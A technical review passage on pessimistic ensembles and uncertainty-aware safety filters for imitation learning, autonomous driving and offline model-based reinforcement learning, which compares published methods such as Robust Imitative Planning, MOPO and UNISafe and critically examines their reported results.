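*Fully General Online Imitation Learning* relies on a mentor who is always available. Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024), in *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, show that some reliance on a mentor is unavoidable. Without further assumptions, any algorithm either asks for help constantly or is nearly certain to cause a catastrophe. If the mentor's behaviour comes from a class that is learnable in a standard sense, the algorithm's rate of asking and its shortfall relative to the mentor can both approach zero. The algorithm in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (2025) asks for help when the current state is far from earlier relevant queries, so it needs a measure of distance instead of disagreement between models.

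Two other papers also keep a set of plausible models. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (2024) applies the argument to harm. If the true theory stays in the set, the real probability that an action causes harm is at most the highest probability given by any theory in the set. *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) uses the cautious imitator to restrain a system that pursues a reward. A common restraint is to penalize the KL divergence between the system's action probabilities and the imitator's. This penalty grows as the imitator's probabilities get lower. Since the imitator uses the minimum probability over the set, which is at most the expert's own, the penalty is at least as strong as one based on the expert.

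The version closest to an ordinary ensemble does not need a true model. In *Consensus Sampling for Safer Generative AI*, Kalai, Kalai and Zamir (2025) draw an output from a randomly chosen model and accept it with a probability equal to the average of the s lowest probabilities the models assign to it, divided by the average over all the models. The procedure abstains after R rejections. The paper proves that the risk of an unsafe output is at most R times the average risk of the s safest models, however "unsafe" is defined and whichever models are safest.

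With s = 1 and R = 1, this is the act-or-ask rule with abstaining in place of asking. The proof is then short, because the sum of the minima over any set of unsafe outputs cannot exceed the sum of any single model's probabilities over that set. But one bad model can make the procedure always abstain. With s = 2, the procedure would abstain in 20% of single rounds instead of 30% for the three members in the first table. Kalai and colleagues also cite experiments in which even harmless language models had very little overlap, which leads to frequent abstention.

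### Why the guarantees do not cover RIP

RIP ranks plans by the ensemble minimum and always takes the best one. Suppose one member gives three actions the probabilities (0.9, 0, 0.1), another gives (0, 0.9, 0.1), and the first member is right. The minima are 0, 0 and 0.1. The imitator would take action 3 with probability 0.1 and otherwise ask the expert. A planner that maximises the minimum takes action 3 every time, ten times as often as the expert. If one of the members is right, the ensemble minimum is still a lower bound on the true log-likelihood of the plan, and RIP chooses the plan with the highest lower bound. This is a reasonable goal, but it does not limit how often any event occurs.

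The right model is also unlikely to be among three or ten trained networks. The imitator in the travel agency kept models with very small posterior weights in its top set, whereas maximum likelihood training produces only networks that fit the data well. If those networks share an error that makes a bad plan look like an expert's, the ensemble minimum, meant as a lower bound, can exceed the true probability. The guarantee from Kalai and colleagues requires less, only that one network be safe in the current scene, but it would apply to RIP only if RIP drew its plans at random and sometimes abstained.

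RIP's scores are also densities. Bounding a probability requires integrating the density over a region, so a log-density of −7 alone does not bound any probability.

The act-or-ask rule itself extends to densities, with an integral in place of the sum. It also works for N(−3, 0.5²) and N(3, 0.5²), the case where the variance failed. The two densities hardly overlap, so the rule would ask almost every time.

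However, the rule would ask the human far too often if applied to whole plans. If two members have bell curves of the same width with centres half a standard deviation apart, the curves overlap by 80% for a single coordinate and the rule asks 20% of the time. With the same difference in each of 80 independent coordinates, the overlap is only 2.5%, and the human would be in control 97% of the time.

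## Searching for a plan under the minimum, and the results in driving

In its basic form, RIP never asks for help. It searches for the best plan it can find, drives the beginning of it and searches again. Filos and colleagues describe a loop with these steps:

1. Sensors record the scene x, and a navigation system supplies a goal G, such as a position further along the route.
2. The planner starts from one or more initial plans, which can be random.
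3. Every member scores the current plan. The planner takes the lowest score and adds the goal term.
4. The planner changes the plan slightly in the direction that raises this total, then repeats steps 3 and 4 a fixed number of times.
5. A low-level controller turns the planned positions into steering, throttle and braking.
6. The car moves, and the loop starts over with a new scene.

The loop assumes that the car always knows its own position accurately. The goal term can take several forms that Rhinehart and colleagues worked out for a single model. A hard goal allows only plans that end at one of a set of points, on a line, or inside a region. A soft goal puts a bell curve around a point, so plans that end farther away score lower but are still allowed. They recommend a soft goal when no expert would drive to the exact point, because the imitation prior can then correct a badly placed goal.

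### How the search follows the lowest member

The direction in step 4 is the gradient, which shows how the total changes when each position in the plan moves a little. If k* is the member with the lowest score for the current plan, the gradient is

∇ log q(y|x; θ_k*) + ∇ log p(G|y)

The other members have no influence on this step. Once the plan has improved under member k*, another member may have the lowest score, and the search then uses that member instead. The goal term is the same for every member, so it doesn't affect which one has the lowest score for a given plan, but it does affect where the plan moves next.

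Suppose a plan consists of one sideways position y in metres, and two ensemble members output N(0, 1²) and N(4, 1²). From a start at y = 1, the second member gives the lower log-likelihood, so the search moves towards 4. Past y = 2, the first member gives the lower one, and the search turns back towards 0. The best plan under the minimum is at y = 2, where the two log-likelihoods are equal. The gradient of the minimum jumps from +2 to −2 there instead of shrinking to zero. If each step is a tenth of the gradient, the plan keeps jumping back and forth by about 20 centimetres. The gradient of the mean log-likelihood is 2 − y, which shrinks smoothly to zero at the same point.

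If the second member's standard deviation is 0.5 instead of 1, the two rules choose different plans. The mean is highest at 3.2, close to the more confident member's prediction, while the minimum is highest at about 2.6. A strong goal can also make the plan depend on only one member. With the original curves and a soft goal at 4 with a tolerance of 0.5, the search under the minimum ends at 3.2. The first member is lower there, so small changes in the second would not affect the plan.

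A score over 40 positions can have many separate peaks, and a gradient search finds only one near its start. Filos and colleagues find the exact minimum over the ensemble by checking all K members, but they cannot guarantee that they find the best-scoring plan. In one experiment they ran the search from 50 random starts.

Filos and colleagues also published a short code example in a blog post, with a plan of eight positions and 20 gradient steps. The code's worst-case option contains a sign error. It negates the scores to turn the maximisation into a minimisation, then takes the smallest negated score, which belongs to the member with the highest score. If two members give a plan −7 and −30, for example, the negated scores are 7 and 30, and the code uses the first member's score when it should use the second's. The best-case option has the opposite error, so the two options are swapped. The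 equation in the paper is correct, and it is unclear from the post whether the experiments used this code, but anyone who copied the code for a replication would test the wrong rule.

The search takes a lot of computation. With five members and 20 steps, one plan from one start requires 100 network evaluations and, under the minimum, 20 gradient calculations. The blog post lists real-time uncertainty estimation as an open problem. *Sequence of Expert* (2025) also criticizes ensembles in general for the computation they require, and proposes alternating between models over time so that only one runs at each step. It adds that there is no straightforward way to combine paths from different models, but this problem doesn't apply to RIP because its members all score the same path.

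Another way to save computation is to replan less often. Jutras-Dubé, Zhang and Bera (2024), in *Adaptive Planning with Generative Models under Uncertainty*, used an ensemble to decide when a simulated walking robot needs a new plan. A large model predicts up to 100 future states, and five small networks each work out the action that leads from one state to the next. The robot executes the average of their actions and keeps its plan until the networks' combined uncertainty passes a threshold. This cut replanning to about 10% of the steps with little or no loss of reward. However, the researchers chose the threshold for each dataset to balance speed and performance, so a robot in a new setting might save less. The ensemble's uncertainty affects only when the robot replans, and the choice of action is not pessimistic.

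### A library of fixed paths

A planner can also score a fixed list of paths and take the best, instead of searching by gradient. Filos and colleagues built this list by sorting the expert plans in the training data into 64 clusters and keeping the central path of each. Every ensemble member scores all 64 paths, and the planner picks the path for which the lowest member score plus the goal term is highest. This is 20 times faster than the gradient search.

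The library did not reduce performance in familiar scenes, but Filos and colleagues found it "not useful" in unfamiliar ones, so they used the gradient search for their main driving tests. All the library's paths come from the training town. If none of them follows the curve of a roundabout, the path with the highest minimum won't follow it either. Filos and colleagues suggest combining the two methods as future work. One way might be to start the gradient search from the best library path, although an unfamiliar scene could still need many steps.

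### Predicted paths in Boston and Singapore

The first test used nuScenes, a public collection of recordings from real cars. The task is open-loop, which means that the planner proposes a path for a recorded scene but never drives it. The average displacement error compares the proposed positions sₜ with the recorded positions sₜ*:

ADE = (1/T) Σₜ ‖sₜ − sₜ*‖

The final displacement error is the distance at the last position only. The table gives both in metres for a single proposed path, over 2,073 scenes from Boston and 1,189 from Singapore.

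| Planner | Boston, average error | Boston, final error | Singapore, final error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 3.64 ± 0.05 | 8.22 ± 0.13 | 8.91 ± 0.08 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 3.53 ± 0.04 | 7.92 ± 0.09 | 8.39 ± 0.03 |
| Ensemble, mean log-likelihood | 3.39 ± 0.03 | 7.62 ± 0.07 | 8.19 ± 0.02 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 3.29 ± 0.03 | 7.45 ± 0.05 | 8.09 ± 0.04 |

The order is the same in every column, and planning by the minimum reduced the average error in Boston by about 10%. But planning by the maximum, which involves no caution, achieved about a third of that reduction, and more than 60% of the reduction in final error in Singapore.

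Filos and colleagues point out that they could not control how the challenge split its scenes into training and test data, so the result shows better performance on new recordings but not necessarily under distribution shift. The challenge also supplied no goals, so the planner could use only the imitation prior, without information about which road the driver meant to take. Filos and colleagues also list average errors of 3.87 to 4.13 for three earlier methods, but they copied these values from the original papers and give the same ones for both cities, so the methods can't be compared city by city.

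*ControlledShifts* (2026), a benchmark built from about 45,000 real driving scenarios in the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, has the control that this test lacked. It splits the scenarios so that the test set differs from the training set in a chosen way, and also splits them at random to provide a condition without a shift. Its results so far cover four single prediction models of different sizes, each trained once per condition, so chance differences between training runs could still affect the comparison.

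### Driving on unfamiliar roads

To test the methods while they controlled a car, Filos and colleagues created CARNOVEL, a set of driving tasks in the CARLA simulator. All methods learned from the simulator's autopilot in Town01 and then drove on 27 routes unlike those in training. Seven have turns that are not right angles, four have hills, five have roundabouts, and eleven run through a busy town. The car drove each route ten times from different initial simulator states. A drive succeeds if the car reaches its destination without an infraction.

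| Planner | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 74 ± 11% | 70 ± 11% | 20 ± 9% | 47 ± 15% |
| Ensemble, maximum | 69 ± 9% | 75 ± 0% | 6 ± 10% | 51 ± 21% |
| Ensemble, mean log-likelihood | 84 ± 14% | 98 ± 8% | 38 ± 6% | 65 ± 23% |
| Ensemble, minimum | 87 ± 14% | 88 ± 13% | 42 ± 6% | 63 ± 5% |

Both cautious rules, the mean and the minimum, beat the single model in all four tasks. The minimum did better than the mean on abnormal turns and roundabouts but worse on hills and in the busy town, and their ranges overlap in every task. Converting the percentages back into completed drives gives totals, out of 270, of about 188 for the mean, 186 for the minimum, 142 for the single model and 137 for the maximum.

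The paper calls the ± figures standard errors, but they match the standard deviation across the ten repetitions. With five roundabout routes, each repetition's success rate must be a multiple of 20%. If nine repetitions succeeded on 40% of routes and one on 60%, the average would be 42% and the standard deviation 6.32, as the paper reports. The standard error of the average would be that deviation divided by √10, or about 2 points. On this reading, the minimum beats the single model on roundabouts by 22 points with a standard error of under 4, which is hard to attribute to the simulator's initial state. The minimum and the mean come close to a clear difference only on the hills, where the mean is ahead by ten points, or four drives out of 40.

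These errors leave out important variation from the choice of routes and from training. The ten drives on a route all use the same road, so 270 drives on 27 routes are much less informative than 270 drives on different routes. On the hills, the planner using the maximum succeeded on three of the four routes in every repetition, probably because it failed on the same route each time. The repetitions also vary only the simulator, and another training run with new random starting weights might change the ranking of the mean and the minimum.

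Infractions per kilometre give a somewhat better picture of the minimum:

| Planner | Abnormal turns | Hills | Roundabouts | Busy town |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 5.6 ± 4.1 | 6.9 ± 4.1 | 6.2 ± 4.7 | 8.5 ± 5.2 |
| Ensemble, maximum | 7.9 ± 3.7 | 5.5 ± 4.0 | 6.8 ± 7.1 | 3.7 ± 5.5 |
| Ensemble, mean log-likelihood | 7.9 ± 5.7 | 0.3 ± 0.5 | 5.5 ± 5.6 | 5.9 ± 4.0 |
| Ensemble, minimum | 4.9 ± 3.6 | 1.8 ± 1.7 | 4.3 ± 1.9 | 3.2 ± 2.0 |

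(The column headings in the paper add a factor of 10⁻³, but its text gives the lowest value as 0.26 infractions per kilometre, which fits the number of failed drives much better.)

Here the minimum has the best value of the four in every task except the hills. On abnormal turns, the mean completed more drives than the single model but had more infractions per kilometre. The errors are so wide that these results at most suggest that the minimum prevents some infractions that the mean allows.

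Both rules were still far from safe. On roundabouts, more than half the drives failed. In the busy town, another method with direct access to the simulator's exact state succeeded in 65% of drives, about the same as the two cautious ensembles. That method failed almost completely on the other three tasks. Filos and colleagues conclude that such a safety-critical task requires better performance.

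### Ensembling or pessimism

The driving results show that the choice of aggregate matters, because the planner that used the maximum also had an ensemble but did no better than a single model. But the maximum is a poor test of whether having several members helps by itself. It favors whichever plan some member overrates most, which could hide a benefit that would appear under a more neutral rule.

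An earlier workshop paper, *Robust Imitative Planning* (2019) by Tigas, Filos and colleagues, compared more rules, including the mixture and the power mean with r = −1, a softer version of the minimum. They trained on 80% of a set of 80,000 scenes from Town 1. The table gives the percentage of chosen plans that left the road in the familiar town, in one unfamiliar town and at roundabouts.

| Planner | Town 1 | Town 5 | Roundabouts |
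|---|---|---|---|
| Single model | 10.6 | 14.9 | 68.0 |
| Maximum | 10.0 | 11.6 | 65.7 |
| Mixture | 10.1 | 11.5 | 65.9 |
| Mean log-likelihood | 5.3 | 6.8 | 32.1 |
| Power mean, r = −1 | 9.1 | 11.8 | 31.4 |
| Minimum | 9.1 | 12.0 | 32.0 |

On roundabouts, the mixture was hardly better than a single model, while the three rules that penalise a very low score from any member halved the failures. This is the clearest evidence that an ensemble alone is not enough on such roads. It also fits the earlier point that the mixture behaves almost like the maximum when members disagree strongly.

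In Town 1 and Town 5, the minimum and the maximum gave similar results and the mean log-likelihood did far better than both, so caution doesn't explain the pattern. The mean may do better because it uses all the members' scores and can average out their separate errors. The minimum and the maximum use only one member's score for each plan, and the mixture and the power mean depend mostly on one when the scores are far apart. If so, the mean helps in two ways, by averaging out errors on ordinary roads and by being sensitive to low scores on roundabouts, and comparing it with the minimum can't separate the two.

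These numbers also warrant caution. The paper gives no usable error estimates, because the value after each ± just repeats the average. The car never drove the plans, and each plan's goal was the position that the autopilot reached, which is more help than a navigation system would provide. Tigas and colleagues used a library of 128 paths, which they found 400 times faster than the gradient search. With a library, the cautious rules halved the failures on roundabouts, which is a little surprising because a later paper found that a library is not useful in unfamiliar scenes. However, the two papers measured different things, and choosing a path that stays on the road is easier than completing a whole roundabout in traffic.

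The comparison in CARNOVEL also does not separate the effect of the rule from the quality of the search. Averaging several log-likelihoods can smooth out peaks that belong to only one member, so the gradient search may find better plans under the mean even if both rules would favor the same ideal plan. Running the search under one rule and ranking its candidates by the other could check this. It would also help to test a single network as large as the whole ensemble and to report results for each member driving alone, since the single model in the comparison could be an unusually weak or strong member.

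### Later tests

*Shifts* (2021) used RIP with the mean aggregate on 600,000 real scenes from the self-driving cars of Yandex, a Russian technology company. The training scenes came from Moscow in dry weather, and the shifted evaluation scenes came from Tel Aviv and Ann Arbor and included rain or snow. The models predicted the paths of other vehicles over the next five seconds. The table gives the average displacement error in metres, weighted by the planner's confidence in each of up to five predicted paths.

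| Type of member | Moscow, one model | Moscow, five models | Shifted, one model | Shifted, five models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple recurrent network | 1.10 | 1.03 | 1.41 | 1.30 |
| Deep imitative model | 1.55 | 1.42 | 1.88 | 1.75 |

Using five models reduced the error by 7% to 8% in every comparison, and the reduction was about as large in Moscow as in the other cities. The ensemble therefore improved predictions overall but hardly narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar places. It also did not improve every measure. With deep imitative models, five models had a slightly worse likelihood score than one on the shifted data. *Shifts* did not test the minimum, and planning a car's own route is a different problem from predicting the paths of other cars, but these results suggest that some of the improvement on nuScenes came from ordinary ensembling.

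*Distribution-aware Goal Prediction and Conformant Model-based Planning for Safe Autonomous Driving* (Francis, Chen and colleagues, 2022) tested a planner without an ensemble on CARNOVEL. One part learns to find obstacles in the camera image, and a normalizing flow proposes several goal positions a short way ahead. A controller then plans a path to each goal, using a model of how the car moves and a curve fitted through the navigator's waypoints. A last part ranks these candidates. The planner succeeded in 83% of drives on abnormal turns, 76% in the busy town, 100% on hills and 80% on roundabouts.

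That is almost twice RIP's success rate on roundabouts, but RIP with the minimum does slightly better on abnormal turns. The comparison is only approximate, because Francis and colleagues took RIP's figures from the original paper instead of rerunning it, and their planner used a camera where RIP used a laser scan. The fitted curve still probably helped. A planner that gets the shape of the road from the navigator doesn't need an imitation model to recognise a roundabout, and it avoids some of the epistemic uncertainty that RIP has to handle.

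An independent rerun produced a much less favourable result. In *Causal Imitative Model for Autonomous Driving* (2021), Samsami, Salehkaleybar and colleagues tested RIP and a single deep imitative model in traffic, using the software framework that Filos and colleagues released. They set 100 tasks in the training town, Town01, and 100 in Town02. The car failed a task if it hit another car or stood almost still for at least 15 seconds before time ran out.

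| Planner | Town01, stuck | Town01, collided | Town02, stuck | Town02, collided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single model's path at constant speed | 0% | 71% | 0% | 71% |
| Single model | 40% | 25% | 30% | 44% |
| RIP | 42% | 35% | 43% | 40% |

RIP failed in 77% of tasks in Town01 and 83% in Town02, compared with 65% and 74% for the single model. It even did worse than a car that followed the single model's path at constant speed and never braked. Samsami and colleagues give no error estimates. If the tasks are independent, the difference between RIP and the single model is about 1.9 standard errors in Town01 and 1.6 in Town02, which is suggestive but not conclusive.

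The rerun doesn't directly contradict the CARNOVEL results, because it used ordinary towns and the difficulty came from other cars. Samsami and colleagues also don't state which aggregate they used. Their single model succeeded far less often than the 92% and 100% that Rhinehart and colleagues had reported in traffic in the same towns, so their implementation or tasks must have differed substantially from the originals.

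Still, the failures show a problem that planning by the minimum probably can't solve. In recordings of good drivers, a car that is standing still usually remains still for the next moment, and a model can learn this pattern without learning the reason for it. If every member of the ensemble learns this pattern, they will all give standing still a high score, so the minimum score will be high too. Rhinehart and colleagues had found that an earlier version of their network gave no preference to moving forward once the car had stopped, and they fixed these cases by adding the state of the traffic light as an input. Samsami and colleagues instead predicted the car's speed separately, from two learned factors that mainly reflect the cars in front. With this change, the share of tasks in which the car got stuck fell to 6% in Town01 and 7% in Town02, and the total failure rates fell to 20% and 38%.

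## Pessimism over learned dynamics and reward models

RIP's members learn what a good driver would do. A density estimator can also learn what will happen next. This kind of estimator, called a dynamics model, takes a state s and an action a and outputs a density q(s′|s, a) over the next state s′. It doesn't indicate which outcomes are good, so the system also needs a reward, which is a number for each step. The system then looks for a policy, a rule for choosing actions, that collects as much reward as possible.

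The survey *World Models* (2026) describes PETS, an early system in which each network in an ensemble outputs a Gaussian distribution over the next state. PETS plans by simulating action sequences with different networks from the ensemble.

Pessimism matters more when the robot can't collect new data. In offline reinforcement learning, the system learns a policy from a fixed set of recordings. If the dynamics model wrongly predicts a high reward somewhere, the search for a good policy will tend to find that place, and no failed attempt will correct the model. Methods that use an ensemble to prevent this work roughly as follows:

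1. Train K dynamics models on the recordings. They usually predict the reward as well.
2. Start from a recorded state and let the current policy choose an action.
3. Draw the next state from one of the members.
4. Measure the members' uncertainty u(s, a) and subtract λu(s, a) from the reward, where λ sets the degree of caution. Alternatively, stop the simulation with a bad final reward if u is too high.
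5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for h steps, and train the policy on the simulated experience.

Two methods from 2020, MOPO by Yu and colleagues and MOReL by Kidambi and colleagues, established this approach. MOPO subtracts a penalty from the reward, while in MOReL's theory the simulated robot goes to a final state with a negative value. Both have a proof that the policy's simulated return, after the penalty, is a lower bound on its real return. But the proofs depend on the distance between the learned dynamics and the true dynamics, which nobody can compute from the recordings. In practice both methods substitute a quantity from the ensemble, and the proofs no longer apply if all members share an error.

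### Which penalty predicts the model's errors

*Revisiting Design Choices in Offline Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Lu, Ball et al., 2021) compared six such quantities. MOPO's penalty is the largest noise that any member predicts, so it doesn't measure how far apart the members' predictions are. MOReL's penalty is the largest distance between two members' mean predictions. If two members predict next positions five metres apart, each with a standard deviation of 10 centimetres, MOReL's penalty is five metres and MOPO's is small.

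Two other candidates were the standard deviation and the variance of the averaged density. This variance is the average of the members' predicted variances plus the variance of their means, so it includes both noise and disagreement. The log-likelihood variance, which RIP also uses, was computed here for a next state drawn from one member. The last candidate was the KL divergence between one member and the rest.

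In the first test, Lu and colleagues trained ensembles on recordings of a simulated robot and evaluated them on recordings of the same robot under other policies. In the second, they trained policies without a penalty and kept the five whose return in the learned model most exceeded their return in the simulator. They then replayed each of the model's steps in the simulator to measure the model's error. The table gives the rank correlation between penalty and error, which is 1 if the penalty ranks all steps correctly and 0 if its ranking is no better than chance. HalfCheetah is a two-legged runner.

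| Penalty | HalfCheetah, other recordings | Hopper, other recordings | HalfCheetah, exploiting policies | Hopper, exploiting policies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Largest predicted noise (MOPO) | 0.78 | 0.71 | 0.58 | 0.73 |
| Largest distance between means (MOReL) | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.58 | 0.75 |
| Standard deviation of the average | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.61 | 0.79 |
| Variance of the average | 0.82 | 0.79 | 0.60 | 0.77 |
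| Log-likelihood variance | 0.13 | 0.36 | 0.04 | 0.50 |
| KL divergence from the rest | 0.03 | 0.11 | −0.02 | 0.22 |

The standard deviation was best or tied for best in every test, probably partly because these simulators are deterministic. Any noise that a member predicts there comes from its imperfect fit to the data, so including that noise in the penalty does no harm. In a truly random system, the same penalty would also discourage actions whose randomness the model predicts accurately.

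RIP's measure, the variance of the members' log-likelihoods, did badly, and Lu and colleagues blame the sensitivity of likelihoods. This can happen when predictions are narrow. If two Gaussian members each have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre and their centres are 5 centimetres apart, their log-densities at the first centre differ by 12.5, which gives a variance of about 39. If the standard deviations and the distance between centres are all 1 metre, the log-densities differ by only 0.5, which gives a variance of about 0.06. The predictions are 20 times as far apart in the second case, but the variance is more than 600 times smaller. Lu and colleagues' test measured errors in predicted positions, so it doesn't show that the log-likelihood variance fails for driving plans, but the result is a reason to compare that variance with simpler measures.

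Lu and colleagues also checked whether a penalty detects wrong predictions or only distance from the recordings. The standard deviation had an AUROC of 90% for detecting the 10% of simulated steps with the largest errors, and 79% for the 10% farthest from any recorded step. Some steps far from the data were still accurate, and a planner benefits from being able to use unfamiliar states where the model is right.

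As Lu and colleagues added models to the ensemble, the penalties that take a maximum over its members changed considerably. The standard deviation and variance changed least. No single number of models was best for all robots and datasets.

The settings had a large effect on the policies. With the standard deviation as the penalty, an automatically adjusted weight and simulations of 20 steps (MOPO had used at most five), the average score over 12 datasets was 49.0, 43% above MOPO's. Tuning the settings separately for each dataset raised the average to 65.2, with the best penalty weight ranging from 0.2 to 39 and the best number of models from 6 to 13. Someone with only fixed recordings might have no safe way to find such settings. COMBO, which lowers the estimated value of unfamiliar actions without measuring disagreement, averaged 64.1 in its own paper, so good scores on these tasks don't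 require an ensemble penalty.

### A filter that avoids uncertain states

A penalty makes uncertain states less attractive, but a high enough reward can outweigh it. *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures* (Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy, 2025) instead treats uncertain states as failures that a robot must avoid. Its method, UNISafe, works with a world model. This is a network that compresses camera images into a list of numbers, called the latent state z, and predicts how z changes with each action.

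A safety filter checks each action that another policy or a human operator proposes, and replaces it if it is too dangerous. It relies on a safety value V. Let ℓ(z) be a margin learned from labelled examples, negative if the state is a failure. Then

V(z) = min { ℓ(z), max over a of V(z′) }

where z′ is the predicted next state. V is the lowest margin the robot will reach if it acts as safely as possible from now on. If V is negative, the model predicts that failure is unavoidable. The filter allows the proposed action when V of the next state is above a small threshold, and otherwise executes the action with the highest V.

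Errors in the world model lead to errors in V. In one example, a simulated car had to avoid a region, but no training image showed the car entering it. When Seo and colleagues simulated the car driving in, the world model predicted images of it jumping to a safe place, so V did not reflect the danger.

UNISafe adds an ensemble of five or ten small networks that predict the next latent state, each with a bell curve. Seo and colleagues trained these separately from the world model because ensembling the world model itself was unstable and expensive. Their measure of disagreement is the Jensen–Rényi divergence,

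u = H₂(average of the members' densities) − average of H₂(member's density), with H₂(p) = −log ∫ p(z)² dz

This is mutual information with a different entropy, chosen because it has an exact formula for Gaussians and needs no sampling. For members N(−0.5, 0.5²) and N(0.5, 0.5²), it gives 0.38, close to the mutual information of 0.34. Like mutual information, it is zero when all members predict the same density, however wide.

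The uncertainty then enters the margin:

margin = min { ℓ(z), κ(ε − u) }

where κ is a positive constant. A state is a failure if the classifier recognises one or if u exceeds the threshold ε. Because V looks ahead, the filter also avoids states from which the robot could no longer stay out of uncertain ones.

Seo and colleagues set ε by conformal prediction, a method that turns held-out data into a threshold with a known error rate. For a block-stacking task, they took 100 held-out trajectories, found the level of u that only 5% of each trajectory's steps exceeded, and set ε to the 96th smallest of these levels. With at least 95% probability, a new trajectory from the same source will then have at most 5% of its steps above ε. This guarantee limits false alarms in familiar situations but doesn't cover how many unfamiliar situations will trigger an alarm.

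#### Tests on a car and a robot arm

In the first test, the simulated car had to stay out of an area that its 1,000 training trajectories never entered. The table shows how well V separated safe from unsafe starting states (the average of its accuracies on the two groups) and how often the car stayed safe when it followed the filter.

| Measure of uncertainty | Accuracy of V | Safe drives |
|---|---|---|
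| Jensen–Rényi divergence | 94% | 97% |
| Variance of the members' means | 93% | 94% |
| Largest predicted noise | 83% | 79% |
| Density of latent state and action | 93% | 77% |
| Density of latent state alone | 78% | 64% |

The density of the latent state did worst, probably because the world model's wrong predictions look like familiar states. The threshold ε mattered more than the choice between the two best measures. Raising ε by 0.3 reduced the accuracy with the Jensen–Rényi divergence from 94% to 71%, and lowering ε by 0.3 reduced the accuracy to about 90%. In the car tests, Seo and colleagues also used the car's true position, which a real robot would lack, to switch off the uncertainty rule outside the map, where driving was safe but unfamiliar.

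In a second car test, the obstacle was known but there were few recordings near it. UNISafe kept the car safe in 82% of drives from 181 difficult starts, compared with 63% for the same filter without the uncertainty rule. Over all safe starts, the two were about equal, at 97% and 98%. V was also equally accurate for both when the training data included 500 or more random trajectories, so the ensemble helped mainly where data was scarce.

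The harder simulated task was to pull the middle block out of a stack of three without dropping the top one. Seo and colleagues ran each filter from 1,000 starting positions.

| Filter | Success | Failure | Unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 58% | 41% | 1% |
| Known failures only | 68% | 30% | 1% |
| With variance of means | 54% | 18% | 28% |
| With largest predicted noise | 64% | 25% | 11% |
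| With density estimate | 66% | 24% | 10% |
| With Jensen–Rényi divergence | 72% | 20% | 8% |

The variance filter failed slightly less often than the Jensen–Rényi filter, although the difference is close to what chance would produce in 1,000 runs. The filters differed clearly in unfinished runs, with 28% for the variance filter and 8% for the Jensen–Rényi filter. This supports separating ignorance from noise, mainly because doing so avoids needless caution.

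On a real robot arm playing Jenga, Seo and colleagues replayed 50 action sequences that had toppled the tower. The tower fell in 8% of replays with UNISafe and in 82% with the filter that covers only known failures. Because all 50 sequences had originally failed, the replays don't show how often UNISafe would interfere with good play.

Seo and colleagues also tested a soft penalty on the block task. A policy trained offline with λ = 0.5 and the same divergence failed in 63% of runs, and in 95% of runs on a harder version with varied block sizes, weights and friction. Adding the UNISafe filter to this policy reduced the failure rates to 26% and 36%, respectively. They conclude that a soft penalty is insufficient for safety. The result supports this, but they report only one value of λ, and Lu and colleagues found that the best value can vary by a factor of more than 100.

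Seo and colleagues propose that the robot stop and ask for human help when even the safest available action has an uncertainty above ε. In Jenga, a change in the colour of the target block didn't trigger a stop, but larger visual changes did.

### When the members agree on a wrong prediction

Seo and colleagues acknowledge that the prediction for a familiar transition can still be biased. Cao and Bansal (2026) tested this in *When World Models Lie* with a simulated car that entered a slippery zone, where it moved 1.5 times as fast as in training. The members of UNISafe's ensemble continued to agree until the car crashed, because they had all learned the normal speed from the same recordings and so made the same wrong prediction.

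Cao and Bansal's alternative uses no ensemble. At each step, their filter compares the latent state that the world model predicted with the one inferred from the next camera image. It then evaluates safety by the lowest V within a certain distance of the predicted state:

V̄ = min V(z) over all z with ‖z − ẑ‖ ≤ q

Here ẑ is the prediction, and the radius q grows when recent errors have been large, up to a fixed limit. The minimum is taken over nearby states instead of ensemble members. In the slippery zone, the errors rose immediately, and the filter steered the car away in time. However, the method can respond only after the world model has begun to make errors.

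Cao and Bansal replayed 20 failing trajectories under each condition on a real robot arm that tipped a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. UNISafe prevented many failures when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out, an action unlike the training data. When the world model received delayed camera images, the best existing filter prevented half as many failures as the new method. The delayed images were familiar, which may be why the ensemble members didn't disagree.

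The same kind of measure that was too insensitive for the car was too sensitive in a simulated task where an arm had to place a globe on a shelf without toppling a vase. After Cao and Bansal changed the world model's time step or delayed its images, UNISafe had the fewest failures of any filter, but its uncertainty crossed the threshold so often that the arm frequently stalled.

One response is to train for uncertainty directly. For their off-road car, Stachowicz and Levine also trained the members to predict widely spread returns for sampled actions beyond the limits the car had explored. This doesn't depend on the members happening to differ, but it covers only the actions sampled in training, so a slippery patch that looks like normal ground would still go unnoticed.

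Members can also share an error because they receive the same latent state. If a safe and an unsafe situation have the same latent state, each member gives the same prediction for both. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026) compares three ways to add safety labels to a world model and finds that safe and unsafe situations overlap least in the latent space when a separate encoder is trained only on those labels. The filter using this encoder blocked the fewest safe actions and reached the most goals.

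#### How wide a worst case should be

*Modeling Latent Disturbances for Robust Decision-Making in World Models* (Seo and Bajcsy, 2026) studies pessimism about chance, such as how slippery a spatula is when the robot can't see the oil on it. Its method, LUCID, trains a second network to change the world model's prediction in whatever way makes V lowest, instead of taking the lowest value over an ensemble. To keep the change plausible, the new prediction must stay within a calibrated KL divergence of the original, and the resulting state must be in-distribution according to a density estimator.

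They tested it on a simulated arm that slides one block onto another, with varying weight and friction.

| Filter | Success | Failure |
|---|---|---|
| None | 44% | 54% |
| Average prediction | 45% | 54% |
| Worst of several sampled predictions | 46% | 50% |
| CVaR over the worst 10% | 39% | 48% |
| Worst case without the familiarity limit | 0% | 43% |
| LUCID | 73% | 19% |

Taking the worst of a few samples hardly helped, because a few samples can easily miss the dangerous outcome. Without the familiarity limit, the second network found physically impossible disasters, and the arm never finished the task. In a version with fixed weight and friction, the filter without this limit reduced failures to zero, but the arm also had no successes.

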